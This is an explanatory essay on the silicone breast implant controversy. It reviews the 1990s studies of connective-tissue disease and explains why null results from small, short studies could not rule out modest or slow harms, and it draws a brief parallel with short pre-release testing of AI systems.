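# Early Safety Assurances About Silicone Breast Implants and Their Lesson for Safety Claims About AI

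## What was the silicone implant controversy, and why compare it with AI?

A silicone breast implant is a silicone rubber shell filled with silicone gel or salt water. Surgeons use it to enlarge a breast or to rebuild one after a mastectomy. From the early 1980s, some women with implants and some of their doctors suspected that silicone escaping from gel-filled implants was causing autoimmune disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took gel implants off general sale in 1992, and hundreds of thousands of women sought compensation through the American courts. During the 1990s, researchers compared women with and without implants and mostly found no link with autoimmune disease, and experts who reviewed the evidence reassured the public on that basis.

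How well those assurances have held up depends on the disease. The link to autoimmune disease is contested. Some large later studies reported one, including an analysis of almost 100,000 patients publicised by the National Center for Health Research, an advocacy group, but a large study in 2026 found none. Nobody has established that implants cause autoimmune disease. There is firm evidence linking implants to one rare cancer of the immune system, breast implant-associated anaplastic large cell lymphoma (BIA-ALCL). *Women with Breast Implants Should Not Need to Wait for Safety Information* (Weitz and Zuckerman, 2020) recounts that the manufacturer Allergan recalled its textured implants worldwide in 2019 because of this cancer.

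The implant controversy is relevant to AI because of the timing of tests and harms. An estimated 5 to 10 million women worldwide received implants (FDA, 2011) on the basis of short tests, though some of the harms they feared would take years to appear. AI companies also test their systems before release, often for only days or weeks, and a popular system can have more users within months than implants had in half a century. These tests can detect some dangers, such as a chatbot giving instructions for making a weapon. Other feared harms would take months or years of use to appear, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the gradual loss of a skill that people no longer practise. A clean result before release is weak evidence about these slower harms, and the implant case shows how weak such evidence can be and what happens when people rely on it.

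### From 1962 to 2006

Practitioners in Japan began injecting silicone directly into the breast shortly after the Second World War, often with disastrous results. In 1961 two American plastic surgeons, Thomas Cronin and Frank Gerow, had the idea of sealing silicone gel in a packet so that it could not move through the body. They developed the implant with Dow Corning, a company that Dow Chemical and Corning Glass Works had founded in 1943 to make silicone products. A woman received the first gel implants in 1962, and Dow Corning began selling them in 1964, according to *In re Dow Corning Corporation* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 1997).

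Little testing supported this. Surgeons already had some experience with silicone in shunts and artificial joints, which encouraged them. *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (Bondurant, Ernster and Herdman, 1999), a report for a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, describes the experiment behind the breast implant. Cronin and Gerow placed silicone shells in 12 dogs for a few days to 18 months and saw no toxicity or other complications. The shells held dextran (a sugar polymer) or a salt solution, not silicone gel.

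US law did not require manufacturers to do more. The FDA had no authority over implants until Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976. The agency then placed breast implants in a middle risk category, which allowed manufacturers to sell them without submitting tests or an application. Somewhat more than 50,000 American women received implants between 1962 and 1970. Bondurant and colleagues estimated that 1 to 1.27 million were living with them in 1988, and 1.5 to 1.8 million by the end of 1997.

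Everyone involved knew that implants could cause local problems. Scar tissue forms around any foreign body, and when it tightens around an implant, the breast becomes hard and misshapen. Shells also ruptured or let gel seep through, and the thinner shells and softer gels of the 1970s made both problems worse. According to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, a manufacturer's internal papers from that decade, later disclosed in litigation, contained no evidence of danger. They did show that the company was more eager to start selling a softer implant than to make sure it was safe.

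The suspicion that implants caused disease throughout the body came from case reports, in which doctors describe one or a few patients. A chronology in *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs* lists reports from 1982 of connective-tissue disease in three Australian women. In January 1982 the FDA proposed moving implants into its strictest category, where manufacturers must show that a device is safe and effective. According to the FDA's *Timeline of Breast Implant Activities* (2004), the agency did not make the change until 1988 and did not call for the data on gel implants until April 1991. Three companies applied that summer, but the agency judged the data too thin for a full review.

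On 6 January 1992 the FDA asked for a voluntary halt to the use of gel implants. On 16 April it replaced the halt with a restriction. Women could get them only in clinical studies, and only for reconstruction after mastectomy, correction of a birth deformity, or replacement of a ruptured implant. Saline implants stayed on sale. The agency said it restricted gel implants because data on their safety and effectiveness were absent after three decades of sales, though it had not found that they caused disease.

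Many people still took the restriction as a finding of harm, and the lawsuits multiplied. There had been a few before. In 1984 a jury awarded Maria Stern $2 million, the first verdict to accept that silicone gel had caused connective-tissue disease. Plaintiffs filed more than 3,000 suits against Dow Corning in 1992, 8,000 in 1993 and 7,000 in 1994. The manufacturers negotiated a joint settlement of $4.2 billion, first announced as paying each woman $200,000 to $2 million, depending on her injury. Some disease categories required fairly little proof, and about 440,000 women filed claims, far more than anyone had planned for. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, each might have received as little as 5% of the promised amount. The settlement fell apart, and Dow Corning, facing more than 19,000 individual suits, filed for bankruptcy on 15 May 1995.

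None of this money is evidence of whether the implants caused disease. Dow Corning said it was willing to settle because its legal costs had passed $200 million in 1994 and the litigation was distracting its managers. Its two owners eventually agreed to fund a reorganisation plan with $2.35 billion while still contesting the claim that silicone gel causes disease, according to *In re Dow Corning Corporation*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The company was still denying that claim when it left bankruptcy in June 2004, according to Fox News' *Dow Corning Emerges From 9 Years of Bankruptcy*. The verdicts are not good evidence either. A doctor who had examined some of the plaintiffs recalled in The Rheumatologist that the juries that found for women in the early cases had little research to go on, and that by 1995 the manufacturers were winning most of the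 trials.

Gel implants returned to general sale in November 2006, when the FDA approved one product from Allergan and one from Mentor. The agency's advisers had been divided over Allergan's implant, voting 9 to 6 for it in 2003 and 5 to 4 against it in 2005, when they backed Mentor's by 7 to 2, according to the FDA's *Silicone Gel-Filled Breast Implant Timeline*. Although the first operation had taken place 44 years earlier, the core studies behind the approvals had followed hundreds of women for only three years in Mentor's case and four in Allergan's. The FDA acknowledged that it had limited data on rare events and long-term outcomes and made further studies a condition of approval.

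### The diseases in question

Connective tissue, such as cartilage, tendon and the deeper layer of the skin, supports the body and holds it together. Connective-tissue diseases are mostly autoimmune illnesses, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. Rheumatoid arthritis inflames and damages the joints. Lupus can affect the skin, joints, kidneys and other organs. Scleroderma, or systemic sclerosis, hardens the skin and sometimes the internal organs. Sjögren's syndrome dries out the eyes and mouth by damaging the glands that make tears and saliva.

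These illnesses are hard to study. They often begin with tiredness and aching joints, which many healthy people also have, and a firm diagnosis can take years. They are also much more common in women than in men and often start at the ages when women get implants, so many women with implants would fall ill by coincidence. If one woman in 10,000 develops a disease each year, there will be about 100 new cases a year among a million women with implants, even if the implants are harmless. In each of those cases, the woman will have had the implant before she became ill.

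Collecting more such histories does not help much. The FDA received 94,120 reports of problems from manufacturers and importers between the end of 1984 and 1995, of which 83,069 arrived in 1992 to 1994, at the height of the publicity. Nobody knew how many women the reports covered, or how many had fallen ill without a report. Bondurant and colleagues therefore treated individual cases as a source of hypotheses. Testing a hypothesis requires comparing how often the illness occurs in women with and without implants.

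### "No effect found" and "an effect of this size ruled out"

In an invented example of such a comparison, researchers follow 10,000 women who have some device and 50,000 who don't for five years, looking for the same rare disease, which strikes one woman in 10,000 each year. They count 6 cases in 50,000 person-years (people multiplied by years) with the device and 25 cases in 250,000 person-years without it, or 1.2 and 1.0 cases per 10,000 person-years. The relative risk, which is the rate among women with the device divided by the rate among women without it, is 1.2.

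Six is a small number, and chance could easily have produced three or ten instead. The confidence interval (conventionally 95%) accounts for this by giving the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, here about 0.5 to 2.9. The device could therefore halve the risk of the disease, leave it unchanged, or nearly triple it. Because the interval includes 1 (no difference), the researchers will report no statistically significant increase, and a newspaper may well report that the device is safe.

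Whether this study could have detected a real danger depends on its statistical power, the probability that it will detect an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. If the device doubles the risk, the study has somewhat less than an even chance of producing a significant result. It is therefore underpowered for a doubling, and a null result was quite likely even if the risk had doubled. Researchers often aim for a power of 80%, but *Replication of null results* (2024) points out that even at that level they will miss a real effect of the assumed size one time in five.

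A study ten times larger might include 100,000 women with the device and 500,000 without, with 60 cases in the first group and 250 in the second. The relative risk is still 1.2 and the difference is still not significant, but the confidence interval narrows to between about 0.9 and 1.6. Neither study found a significant effect, but only the larger one ruled out a doubling of the risk. Neither ruled out a 30% increase, which would mean about 30 extra cases a year among a million women.

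The argument about implants depends on the difference between finding no effect and ruling out an effect of a given size. "No effect was found" reports the result of a search, and a poor search can produce that result as easily as a good one. "An effect of this size was ruled out" is a claim about the device, and it always needs a number for the size. The usual significance test cannot support the second claim, because it can only provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, never for it, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. Yet around half of the published papers across several research fields treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect, according to *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing to estimation* (2022).

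In the 1990s, the FDA was fairly careful in what it said about implants and immune-related disease. After the first large studies, it told patients that women with implants were "not at a greatly increased risk" of such disease. The word "greatly" leaves room for a modest increase. Pharma Intelligence's *Silicone breast implants* reported that David Kessler, then head of the agency, welcomed two early studies that had found no association but said much more work was needed before anyone could offer women real reassurance.

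Studying more women does not solve the problem of latency, the time between first exposure and the appearance of harm. If the device in the example causes disease only after ten years, both invented studies will miss it because they stopped at five. The total number of person-years doesn't show how long each woman was followed. Fifty thousand person-years could mean 10,000 women followed for five years or 2,500 followed for twenty, and only the second study could detect a harm that takes ten years to appear.

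Doctors already had reason to worry that harm from silicone could take years to appear. Between 1965 and 1975, a few American doctors had FDA permission to inject purified silicone into parts of the body other than the breast. The results looked promising at first, but problems appeared anywhere from a few years to 28 years later. When the large studies of breast implants began, few women had had implants long enough for such slow harm to show. In a 1988 US government survey, 70% of the implantations had taken place since 1981, so at the start of the 1990s most women with implants had had them for less than ten years.

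## What did the studies and reviews of the 1990s conclude?

In 1992, when the FDA restricted gel implants, researchers had hardly begun to test whether they caused connective-tissue disease. A 1988 study had no comparison group and relied on replies from 125 patients of one private practice. By 1999, Bondurant and colleagues could review 17 studies for the Institute of Medicine. Only one showed a significant increase in connective-tissue disease among women with implants, but it was by far the largest.

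### Studies that found no increase

The first of the well-known studies came from Olmsted County, Minnesota, where the Mayo Clinic and a few other providers treat almost everyone and link their records. In *Risk of Connective-Tissue Diseases and Other Disorders after Breast Implantation*, Gabriel, O'Fallon and colleagues (1994) identified all 749 women in the county who had received implants between 1964 and 1991 and matched each with two women of about the same age without implants. Nurses read every woman's full medical record. Over an average of 7.8 years, 5 women with implants developed a connective-tissue disease, compared with 10 in the comparison group, which was twice as large. The relative risk was 1.06, with a confidence interval of 0.34 to 2.97.

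The researchers had at least ten years of records for only 36% of the women, and they warned that they could not properly assess harm that took longer to appear. But the *Health Update* in the British newspaper The Independent told readers that this "large-scale study of 749 women" gave strong evidence that implants are safe.

A year later, *Silicone breast implants and the risk of connective-tissue diseases and symptoms* (Sánchez-Guerrero, Colditz and colleagues, 1995) used data from a long-running survey of American nurses. Of the 87,501 women followed, 1,183 had implants, and they were followed for an average of 9.9 years after surgery. The researchers included data only through May 1990, before the wave of publicity, so that news reports could not influence the women's answers. Rheumatologists checked the medical records and confirmed 516 cases of connective-tissue disease. Three of these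 were in women with implants, which gave a relative risk of 0.6 (0.2 to 2.0).

This study's upper limit of 2.0 leaves room for a doubling of risk, and its result rests on three women, so a fourth case would have raised the estimate by a third. That is hard to reconcile with Bondurant and colleagues' view that the study was powerful enough to rule out all but the smallest risk. In their critical review, *Do Breast Implants Cause Disease?*, Lieberman and Zuckerman (2000) pointed out that some nurses had dated their implants to between 1952 and 1961, before silicone implants existed, and that these wrong dates inflated the average follow-up.

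A larger Swedish study received much less publicity. Nyrén, Yin and colleagues (1998), in *Risk of connective tissue disease and related disorders among women with breast implants*, used national hospital registers to follow 7,442 women with implants for an average of eight years. Twenty-nine were hospitalized with a connective-tissue disease, compared with 25.5 expected from national rates, a ratio of 1.1 (0.8 to 1.6). The researchers then read the women's files and found that 12 of the 29 had been ill before they got their implants and 2 had been misdiagnosed. After similar corrections in a comparison group of women who had had breast reductions, the relative risk was 0.8 (0.5 to 1.4).

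The Swedish registers covered only hospital patients, so the study missed women treated only by their own doctors. A Danish study of 2,570 women with implants had the same limitation and also found no significant increase.

Because scleroderma is rare, it is more efficient to start with patients and count how many had implants before they became ill. Hochberg and colleagues did this in 1996 with 837 women who had scleroderma and 2,507 women of similar age and race from the same areas. They found that 1.31% of the patients and 1.24% of the other women had implants. The odds ratio, a measure similar to the relative risk, was 1.07 (0.53 to 2.13). The patients filled in a questionnaire while the other women answered by telephone, and some patients with implants may have died before the study began. Bondurant and colleagues still considered the study good evidence against a link. Similar studies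 in Michigan and Sydney also found no increase, but they included only two and three scleroderma patients with implants, respectively.

### The largest study

*Self-reported Breast Implants and Connective-Tissue Diseases in Female Health Professionals* (Hennekens, Lee and colleagues, 1996) did without detailed records so that it could cover more women. Between September 1992 and May 1995, the researchers posted questionnaires to 1.75 million women who worked in health care, and 395,543 sent back usable replies. Of these women, 10,830 reported implants and 11,805 reported a connective-tissue disease. There were 231 who reported both, compared with five in the Minnesota study and three in the nurses' study. The relative risk of disease for women who reported implants was 1.24 (1.08 to 1.41).

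The relative risk estimates for the individual diseases were all above 1, from 1.15 for lupus to 1.84 for scleroderma, although none of the five main diseases showed a statistically significant increase on its own. The risk did not clearly rise with the number of years since surgery, as it might if the harm built up slowly. Hennekens and colleagues thought chance was an unlikely explanation in so large a sample. They concluded that their data ruled out a large hazard and suggested a small one, but accepted that bias could also explain the result.

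Reviewers thought bias was the better explanation. Only 24% of the women had replied, and implants were about twice as common among those who did as in the general population, so women with implants had probably been more willing to reply. If women who had implants and were also ill were the most willing, the survey would show a link between implants and illness even if none existed.

Nobody had checked the reported diseases against medical records, and people often misreport such diagnoses. Janowsky, Kupper and Hulka (2000), in *Meta-Analyses of the Relation Between Silicone Breast Implants...*, cited a study in which only one in five people who reported rheumatoid arthritis had it. The questionnaires also went out at the height of the publicity, when a woman with implants had good reason to see an aching joint as the start of a disease.

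These objections are reasonable, but they do not show that the increase was false. If women with and without implants make the same mistakes about their diagnoses, the errors make any real difference look smaller, moving the relative risk towards 1. The errors raise the relative risk only if women with implants over-report more than other women. The reviewers inferred from the publicity that they had, but did not measure it.

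Lieberman and Zuckerman complained that reviewers had criticised self-reports only in the one study that found a risk. For diagnoses, the complaint is mostly unfair, because only Hennekens and colleagues relied on women's own reports of definite connective-tissue disease. Several other research teams relied on women's own reports of whether they had implants, but when they checked a sample of those reports, they usually found at least 94% correct.

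### Symptoms without a diagnosis

Many women who blamed their implants had fatigue, aching muscles, poor memory and other complaints that fitted no recognised disease, rather than lupus or scleroderma. Some rheumatologists believed that silicone caused a new disease. *Science Under Pressure* (Stauber and Rampton, 1996), an article hostile to the manufacturers, quoted critics who said that the Minnesota and nurses' studies had looked for the wrong illnesses.

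The evidence on symptoms was more mixed than the evidence on diagnosed disease. Researchers in Alberta compared 1,576 women who had implants with 727 who had had other cosmetic surgery. Connective-tissue disease was equally common in both groups (relative risk 1.0, 0.45 to 2.22), but the women with implants had significantly more muscle pain, headaches, numbness and trouble thinking. In Amsterdam, 37% of women with implants reported symptoms that had begun after surgery, against 21% of the comparison group. But the Dutch researchers sent their questionnaires during the publicity, so their result is open to the same doubt as the American survey's.

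Bondurant and colleagues concluded there was no new disease but did not question that the women were ill. They objected that the proposed definition required the patient to have had a silicone implant, so no woman without one could have the disease. This made it impossible to test whether the disease was more common in women with implants. They also noted that the symptoms were common in the general population.

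### From results to conclusions

Britain's Chief Medical Officer set up an Independent Review Group in May 1997. Its seven members reported in July 1998 that there was no epidemiological evidence linking gel implants to any established connective-tissue disease. According to a health minister's answer in Hansard (1999), the group also concluded that gel implants carried no greater health risk than other surgical implants.

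In the United States, Judge Sam Pointer, who oversaw the federal implant lawsuits, appointed four scientists to advise the courts. In late 1998, this National Science Panel reported finding no meaningful or consistent association between implants and connective-tissue disease. The two sides interpreted the report differently, according to the CBS News article *Panel: Implants Not Linked To Disease*. A lawyer for Dow Corning saw it as part of a trend of courts rejecting the idea that implants cause disease. Diana Zuckerman, who later co-wrote the critical review with Lieberman, said the report did not rule out problems and really meant "We don't know".

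The Institute of Medicine's 13-member committee, which worked at the request of Congress, went further. It first found "insufficient evidence" to support an association, which could mean merely that researchers had looked and found nothing. In the next sentence, it restated this as evidence that there was no association. It therefore saw "no justification for the use of resources in further epidemiological exploration" of the question.

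Gabriel and colleagues, whose study was one of the 17 the committee reviewed, had been much more cautious. They wrote in 1994 that their results "cannot be considered definitive proof of the absence of an association". They suggested following the same women for longer, and thought a definitive answer would require a large multicentre study following women for at least ten years.

The committee argued mainly that researchers in several countries, using different methods, had repeatedly found no increase. Such agreement makes it less likely that the results are due to chance or to a flaw in a single study. It does not rule out a flaw that most of the studies share, and most of them had followed women for ten years or less on average. The committee also did not give a figure for the risk it considered excluded. Elsewhere in the volume, it accepted that no data could ever completely rule out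 an effect on the immune system.

The committee considered ruptures, repeat operations and other local complications to be the main safety problem, and it may have thought that research money would do more good if spent on those complications. But if researchers had stopped studying connective-tissue disease in 1999, they would have missed any harm that takes 15 or 20 years to appear.

A year later, Janowsky and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into a weighted average. It came from the work of the court's panel, which had included Hulka. They had 20 studies, but the survey of health professionals carried 80% of the weight in the main calculation, so they ran it with and without that survey. The table gives the relative risks and their 95% confidence intervals.

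| Disease | With the survey | Without the survey |
|---|---|---|
| All connective-tissue diseases | 1.14 (1.01–1.28) | 0.80 (0.62–1.04) |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 1.15 (0.97–1.36) | 1.04 (0.72–1.51) |
| Lupus | 1.01 (0.74–1.37) | 0.65 (0.35–1.23) |
| Scleroderma | 1.30 (0.86–1.96) | 1.01 (0.59–1.73) |
| Sjögren's syndrome | 1.47 (1.01–2.14) | 1.42 (0.65–3.11) |

There is a small but significant increase in connective-tissue disease overall only when the survey is included. Janowsky and colleagues based their conclusion on the figures that excluded it, both because of the doubts about bias and because its overall result differed from the average of the other studies by more than chance would easily explain. They reported both sets of figures in the body of the paper, but in the abstract they gave only the lower set and did not mention that it left out the survey, which was the largest study.

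Leaving out the survey hardly changed the estimate for Sjögren's syndrome, but it removed most of the data, which widened the confidence interval enough to include 1. Janowsky and colleagues acknowledged Sjögren's as a possible exception to their conclusion, but they doubted the diagnoses because a proper diagnosis requires a salivary gland biopsy.

They also estimated how much disease implants would cause if the higher figures were right, assuming that 1% of women had them. Among 10 million American women, there are about 4,400 new cases of the five main diseases each year, and implants would account for about six of them. That small share is the best argument that the dispute mattered little for public health. Among the 100,000 women with implants, there would be one extra case a year for every 16,000 women, and the extra cases would add up over decades of use.

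People often cited these reviews as if each were a separate proof. A critic objected in the National Center for Health Research's *Testimony at FDA on Silicone Gel Breast Implants* that the Institute of Medicine and the meta-analysis had relied on the same studies, and that the Minnesota and nurses' studies were key components of both. The objection is correct. The reviewers confirmed one another's reading of the evidence but added no new patients.

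A count of studies can mislead in a similar way. The Rheumatologist compared 20 studies that found no risk with one that did. Such a count gives a study with three cases among women with implants the same weight as one with 231.

### Who paid for the research

Some of the studies' funding came from groups with a stake in the results. Gabriel and colleagues had grants from the US National Institutes of Health and the Plastic Surgery Educational Foundation. According to Stauber and Rampton, Dow Corning and other manufacturers had channelled money to the study through the foundation. Nyrén and colleagues declared that their funding came indirectly from Dow Corning, through the International Epidemiology Institute, where three of them worked.

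The nurses' study is more disputed. Its authors said they had received no direct funding from Dow Corning. Stauber and Rampton cited a plaintiffs' lawyer's estimate that, while the study was under way, the company had given at least $7 million to the hospital where some of the researchers worked. They also reported that Matthew Liang, one of the study's authors, had consulted for the manufacturers' law firms. Liang later left a second Harvard study, which Dow Corning was funding, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

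Critics thought the funding was strategic. Stauber and Rampton quoted a 1992 memo in which the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller warned Dow Corning that its credibility was low and that its message needed scientific support from third parties. The best-known defender of the studies was Marcia Angell, an editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published both the Minnesota and the nurses' study. She argued that only science could settle the question and dismissed the complaints to the FDA as coincidence.

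The British government, the US courts and the US health department paid for the expert reviews, so industry money does not directly explain their conclusions. But the reviewers depended on studies that others had chosen to fund. Janowsky and colleagues looked for each study's funding source when they collected data. They compared studies by design, by year of diagnosis and by whether researchers had checked medical records, but published no comparison by funder.

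Industry funding is a reason to examine a study closely, but it does not make the result wrong. The most serious criticisms applied regardless of who funded the studies. In April 1996, David Kessler, then head of the FDA, and several other physicians published an assessment of the 13 available studies. According to Stauber and Rampton, they found flaws in every study, including too few women to rule out rare outcomes, poorly chosen comparison groups and follow-up that was too short.

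## How large a risk could those studies have detected?

Case reports linked implants to scleroderma more often than to any other disease, but scleroderma is very rare. Gabriel and colleagues, who studied 749 women with implants in Minnesota, assumed that 1.6 in 100,000 women develop it each year. They calculated that researchers would have to follow 62,000 women with implants and 124,000 without for an average of ten years to detect a doubling of that rate.

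### How many cases to expect

The 749 women contributed 5,847 person-years. At a rate of 1.6 cases of scleroderma per 100,000 person-years, the expected number of cases is 0.09 if implants do not raise the risk and 0.19 if they double it. With so few expected cases, the useful figure is the probability that a study of this size would observe none.

For rare events that occur independently, the probability of seeing none is e^(−m), where m is the expected number and e is about 2.718. That probability is 91% if implants had no effect (m = 0.09) and 83% if they doubled the risk (m = 0.19). The Minnesota researchers saw no scleroderma among the women with implants, but that result was likely in either case.

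The study that Gabriel and colleagues said was needed would have collected 620,000 person-years from women with implants, about 106 times as many as their own study did. About 10 cases would be expected among those women if implants were harmless, and 20 if implants doubled the risk. The comparison group, twice as large, would be expected to have 20 cases either way. Gabriel and colleagues did not state what power they had in mind, but a standard approximation gives this design roughly a 60% chance of detecting a doubled risk. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 100,000 women with implants and 200,000 without.

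Enough women had implants to make such a study possible, though Gabriel and colleagues expected it to be very expensive and slow. When the FDA approved gel implants in 2006, it told each of the two manufacturers to follow at least 40,000 women for ten years. In *Breast Implant Illnesses*, a review for an advocacy group, Zuckerman and Srinivasan read this as an admission that earlier studies had been too small or too short, and the arithmetic for scleroderma supports them.

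If implants doubled the risk of scleroderma, there would be about 24 extra cases a year among 1.5 million women with implants, in addition to the 24 that would occur anyway. Doctors could overlook an increase that small, but it would still matter because scleroderma can be fatal.

### The rule of three

Researchers who see no cases can still work out how high the true rate might be by finding the rate at which they would have only a 5% chance of seeing none. When three cases are expected, the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5%. So if n is the number of people or person-years observed, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n.

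In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death has shown only that the death rate is probably below 3%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators also want companies to apply the rule when a side effect that never appeared in trials turns up after a drug goes on sale.

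For scleroderma in the Minnesota study, the limit is 3/5,847, or about 51 cases per 100,000 women a year, which is 32 times the background rate. The study's own data on scleroderma could not rule out any risk below that limit. The limit is not an estimate of the true risk, and nobody had reason to think the true risk was anywhere near that high.

The table shows the same calculation for three studies that found no confirmed new cases of scleroderma among women with implants. Each calculation uses the rate of 1.6 per 100,000.

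| Study | Person-years with implants | Cases expected if the risk doubled | Chance of seeing none even then | Upper limit, as a multiple of the background rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and colleagues | 5,847 | 0.19 | 83% | 32 |
| Sánchez-Guerrero and colleagues | at most 11,700 | 0.37 | 69% | at least 16 |
| Nyrén and colleagues | 59,592 | 1.9 | 15% | 3 |

The figure for the nurses' study is 1,183 women multiplied by an average of 9.9 years since surgery. It is a maximum because some women had surgery before the study began in 1976.

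The Swedish study by Nyrén and colleagues was ten times the size of the Minnesota one, and its limit is a tenth as high. It found no new cases of scleroderma among the women with implants, which is modest evidence against a doubling of the risk. The researchers acknowledged that they had limited ability to detect a modest increase in such a rare disease. The hospital register listed one case among the women with implants, which gave an upper limit of 4.4 times the expected number, but that woman's records showed that she was ill before the operation.

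Small numbers can also create a false alarm. The register listed three cases of scleroderma among the Swedish women who had breast reductions. That was five times the expected number, and the excess was statistically significant (confidence interval 1.04 to 14.7), but hardly anyone would conclude that breast reduction causes scleroderma.

### "All but the smallest risk"

Bondurant and colleagues believed that the nurses' study could rule out all but the smallest risk, although the upper limit of its confidence interval was 2.0. The study had little power because it had so few cases. Its relative risk of 0.6 was based on three cases, which implies that about five were expected. A statistically significant increase would have required about 11. If implants doubled the risk, the researchers would expect ten cases and have about a 42% chance of seeing 11 or more. If implants raised the risk by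 24%, as the survey of health professionals suggested, the chance would be about 5%.

A doubling would not be a small risk either. The incidence figures that Janowsky and colleagues collected add up to about 44 new cases of the five main diseases per 100,000 women a year. Doubling that rate would mean about 440 extra cases a year among a million women with implants.

Combining the diseases also hides differences between them. About three-quarters of the nurses with a confirmed disease had rheumatoid arthritis, including all three who had implants. Only 14 of the 513 patients without implants had scleroderma. If implants doubled the risk of scleroderma but did not affect the risk of the other diseases, the combined relative risk would be only about 1.03. For rheumatoid arthritis alone, the upper limit was 2.6.

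Because its diagnoses were checked and its cut-off date was early, the study is still reasonable evidence against a large increase in connective-tissue disease as a whole, but the committee claimed it showed much more.

### Limits that more women would not remove

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical research, advises anyone reading a report of no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. Enrolling more women addresses only the second question. The implant studies had four other weaknesses that a larger sample would not have fixed.

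Many of the women had not had their implants for long. About half of those in the Swedish study had surgery in 1987 or later, so their follow-up could have lasted seven years at most. In a Houston study of breast cancer patients, the average follow-up after implant surgery was 1.9 years. Short follow-up can hide a slow harm even when some women stay in a study long enough to develop it. Suppose implants double the risk of a disease, but only after ten years, and a fifth of a study's person-years come after that point. The relative risk for the whole study would be 1.2.

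Janowsky and colleagues found only two studies with enough data on disease ten or more years after surgery, and neither suggested that risk depended on the time since the operation. One was the nurses' study, whose three cases could hardly show a trend. The other was the survey of health professionals, which they had left out of their main conclusion because they thought it was biased. If women with implants over-reported illness to the same degree however long ago they had surgery, the bias would not hide a trend, so the survey offers some reassurance. But the two studies together are not much evidence for dismissing a harm that takes years to appear. The Danish researchers later followed their cosmetic patients for another five years. Many connective-tissue diseases are rare, and Fryzek, Holmich and colleagues, in *A nationwide study of connective tissue disease and other rheumatic conditions...*,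 thought continued follow-up was warranted.

The Swedish and Danish studies counted only hospital patients. If hospitals admit the same share of sick women with and without implants, the relative risk will still be right on average, though there will be fewer cases and a wider confidence interval. But if implants mainly cause mild disease, a hospital register will miss most of the harm. Nyrén and colleagues pointed out that doctors are likely to investigate hospital patients more thoroughly, which makes the diagnoses more reliable. They also thought that women with implants might be more likely to receive a diagnosis because they already see doctors about their implants, which would make implants look more dangerous than they are.

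Most of the studies concentrated on established diseases. *Epidemiology of silicone-related disease* (1994) argued that such studies would be unlikely to detect a new illness if silicone caused one. An article in the American Journal of Public Health, *Silicone breast implants: epidemiological evidence of sequelae* (1999), described how each of the main studies could miss a mild illness. The Minnesota study would miss it if the woman never saw a doctor, the nurses' study if she was never diagnosed, and the Scandinavian studies if she was never hospitalized.

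Bondurant and colleagues replied that several research teams had looked beyond the classic diagnoses and found no significant link with atypical disease. Sánchez-Guerrero and colleagues, for example, checked for 41 signs, symptoms and laboratory findings. The relative risk of having any of them was 0.7 (0.3 to 1.6), although for symptoms that the nurses reported themselves it was 1.5 (0.9 to 2.4). The committee's reply is harder to reconcile with the survey of health professionals, in which women with implants were 30% more likely to report "other" connective-tissue diseases, including mixed forms, a statistically significant increase. A study of patients with ill-defined connective-tissue disease in Michigan and Ohio gave an odds ratio of 2.27, but only three of the patients had implants and the confidence interval ran from 0.67 to 7.71. Researchers had looked for atypical disease, but not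 well enough to settle whether it was linked to implants.

Finally, researchers usually studied different types of implant together. In a sample of 2,500 of the Swedish women, 56% had gel implants, 24% had saline ones and 12% had double-lumen implants, which have two compartments. If only the gel and double-lumen implants doubled the risk, the relative risk across all the women would be about 1.7. Bondurant and colleagues accepted that they could draw no conclusions about either gel or saline implants because so few researchers had separated the two.

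Janowsky and colleagues pooled the few results for gel implants alone. All the relative risks were below 1, so they did not support the idea that including saline implants had masked a danger from gel. But the confidence intervals were wide, with upper limits of 2.25 for scleroderma and 5.23 for lupus, the latter based on a single study. They also found too little information on ruptures and leaks to analyse them, although the original suspicion was about silicone that had escaped from the implant.

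### What the studies could exclude together

Case-control studies like that of Hochberg and colleagues are better suited to rare diseases because they start with patients. The researchers would have needed to follow healthy women for about 52 million person-years to find 837 new cases of scleroderma. Eleven of the patients had implants, far more than the 0.09 cases expected in the Minnesota study. These women had received their implants a median of 11 years before diagnosis, so the study could also detect harm that took a decade to appear.

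According to Bondurant and colleagues, Hochberg's study had 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 1.8, but its confidence interval extended to 2.13, so it did not exclude 1.8. Researchers usually calculate power before they have results, using assumptions that include how many women will have implants, whereas they calculate the confidence interval from the data they collect. Only 31 of the 2,507 women in the comparison group had implants, and with so few, the chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.8 comes out closer to 50%. The study was still much more informative about scleroderma than the Minnesota or nurses' study.

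Pooling studies increases the power to detect a risk, just as enlarging a single study does. Janowsky and colleagues calculated that their meta-analysis had about 80 to 90% power to detect relative risks of 1.5 to 2.0 when it included the survey of health professionals. Without the survey, the power to detect a doubling of risk fell to roughly 70% or less for scleroderma, lupus and Sjögren's syndrome. Their reassuring conclusion about these diseases came from the analysis without the survey, which had less than the customary power.

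For all connective-tissue diseases together, the pooled evidence was stronger. The upper limit was 1.28 with the survey and 1.04 without it. The 1.04 figure depends heavily on a study of one rheumatology practice in Atlanta, so it is not reliable enough to rule out an increase of more than 4%.

The Atlanta researchers compared patients who had connective-tissue disease with other patients of the same practice, and found that implants were only about half as common among those with the disease (odds ratio 0.52, 0.29 to 0.92). Implants are unlikely to protect women from arthritis. Women with implants may have been more inclined to see a rheumatologist about minor complaints, which would have made implants more common in the comparison group. The Atlanta study carried about a fifth of the weight in the pooled figure that excludes the survey. Removing the study from that figure gives a relative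 risk of about 0.89, with an upper limit of about 1.2.

Janowsky and colleagues identified a bias in the opposite direction. Their main method could not use studies in which no woman with implants had the disease in question, so it left out some of the most reassuring results.

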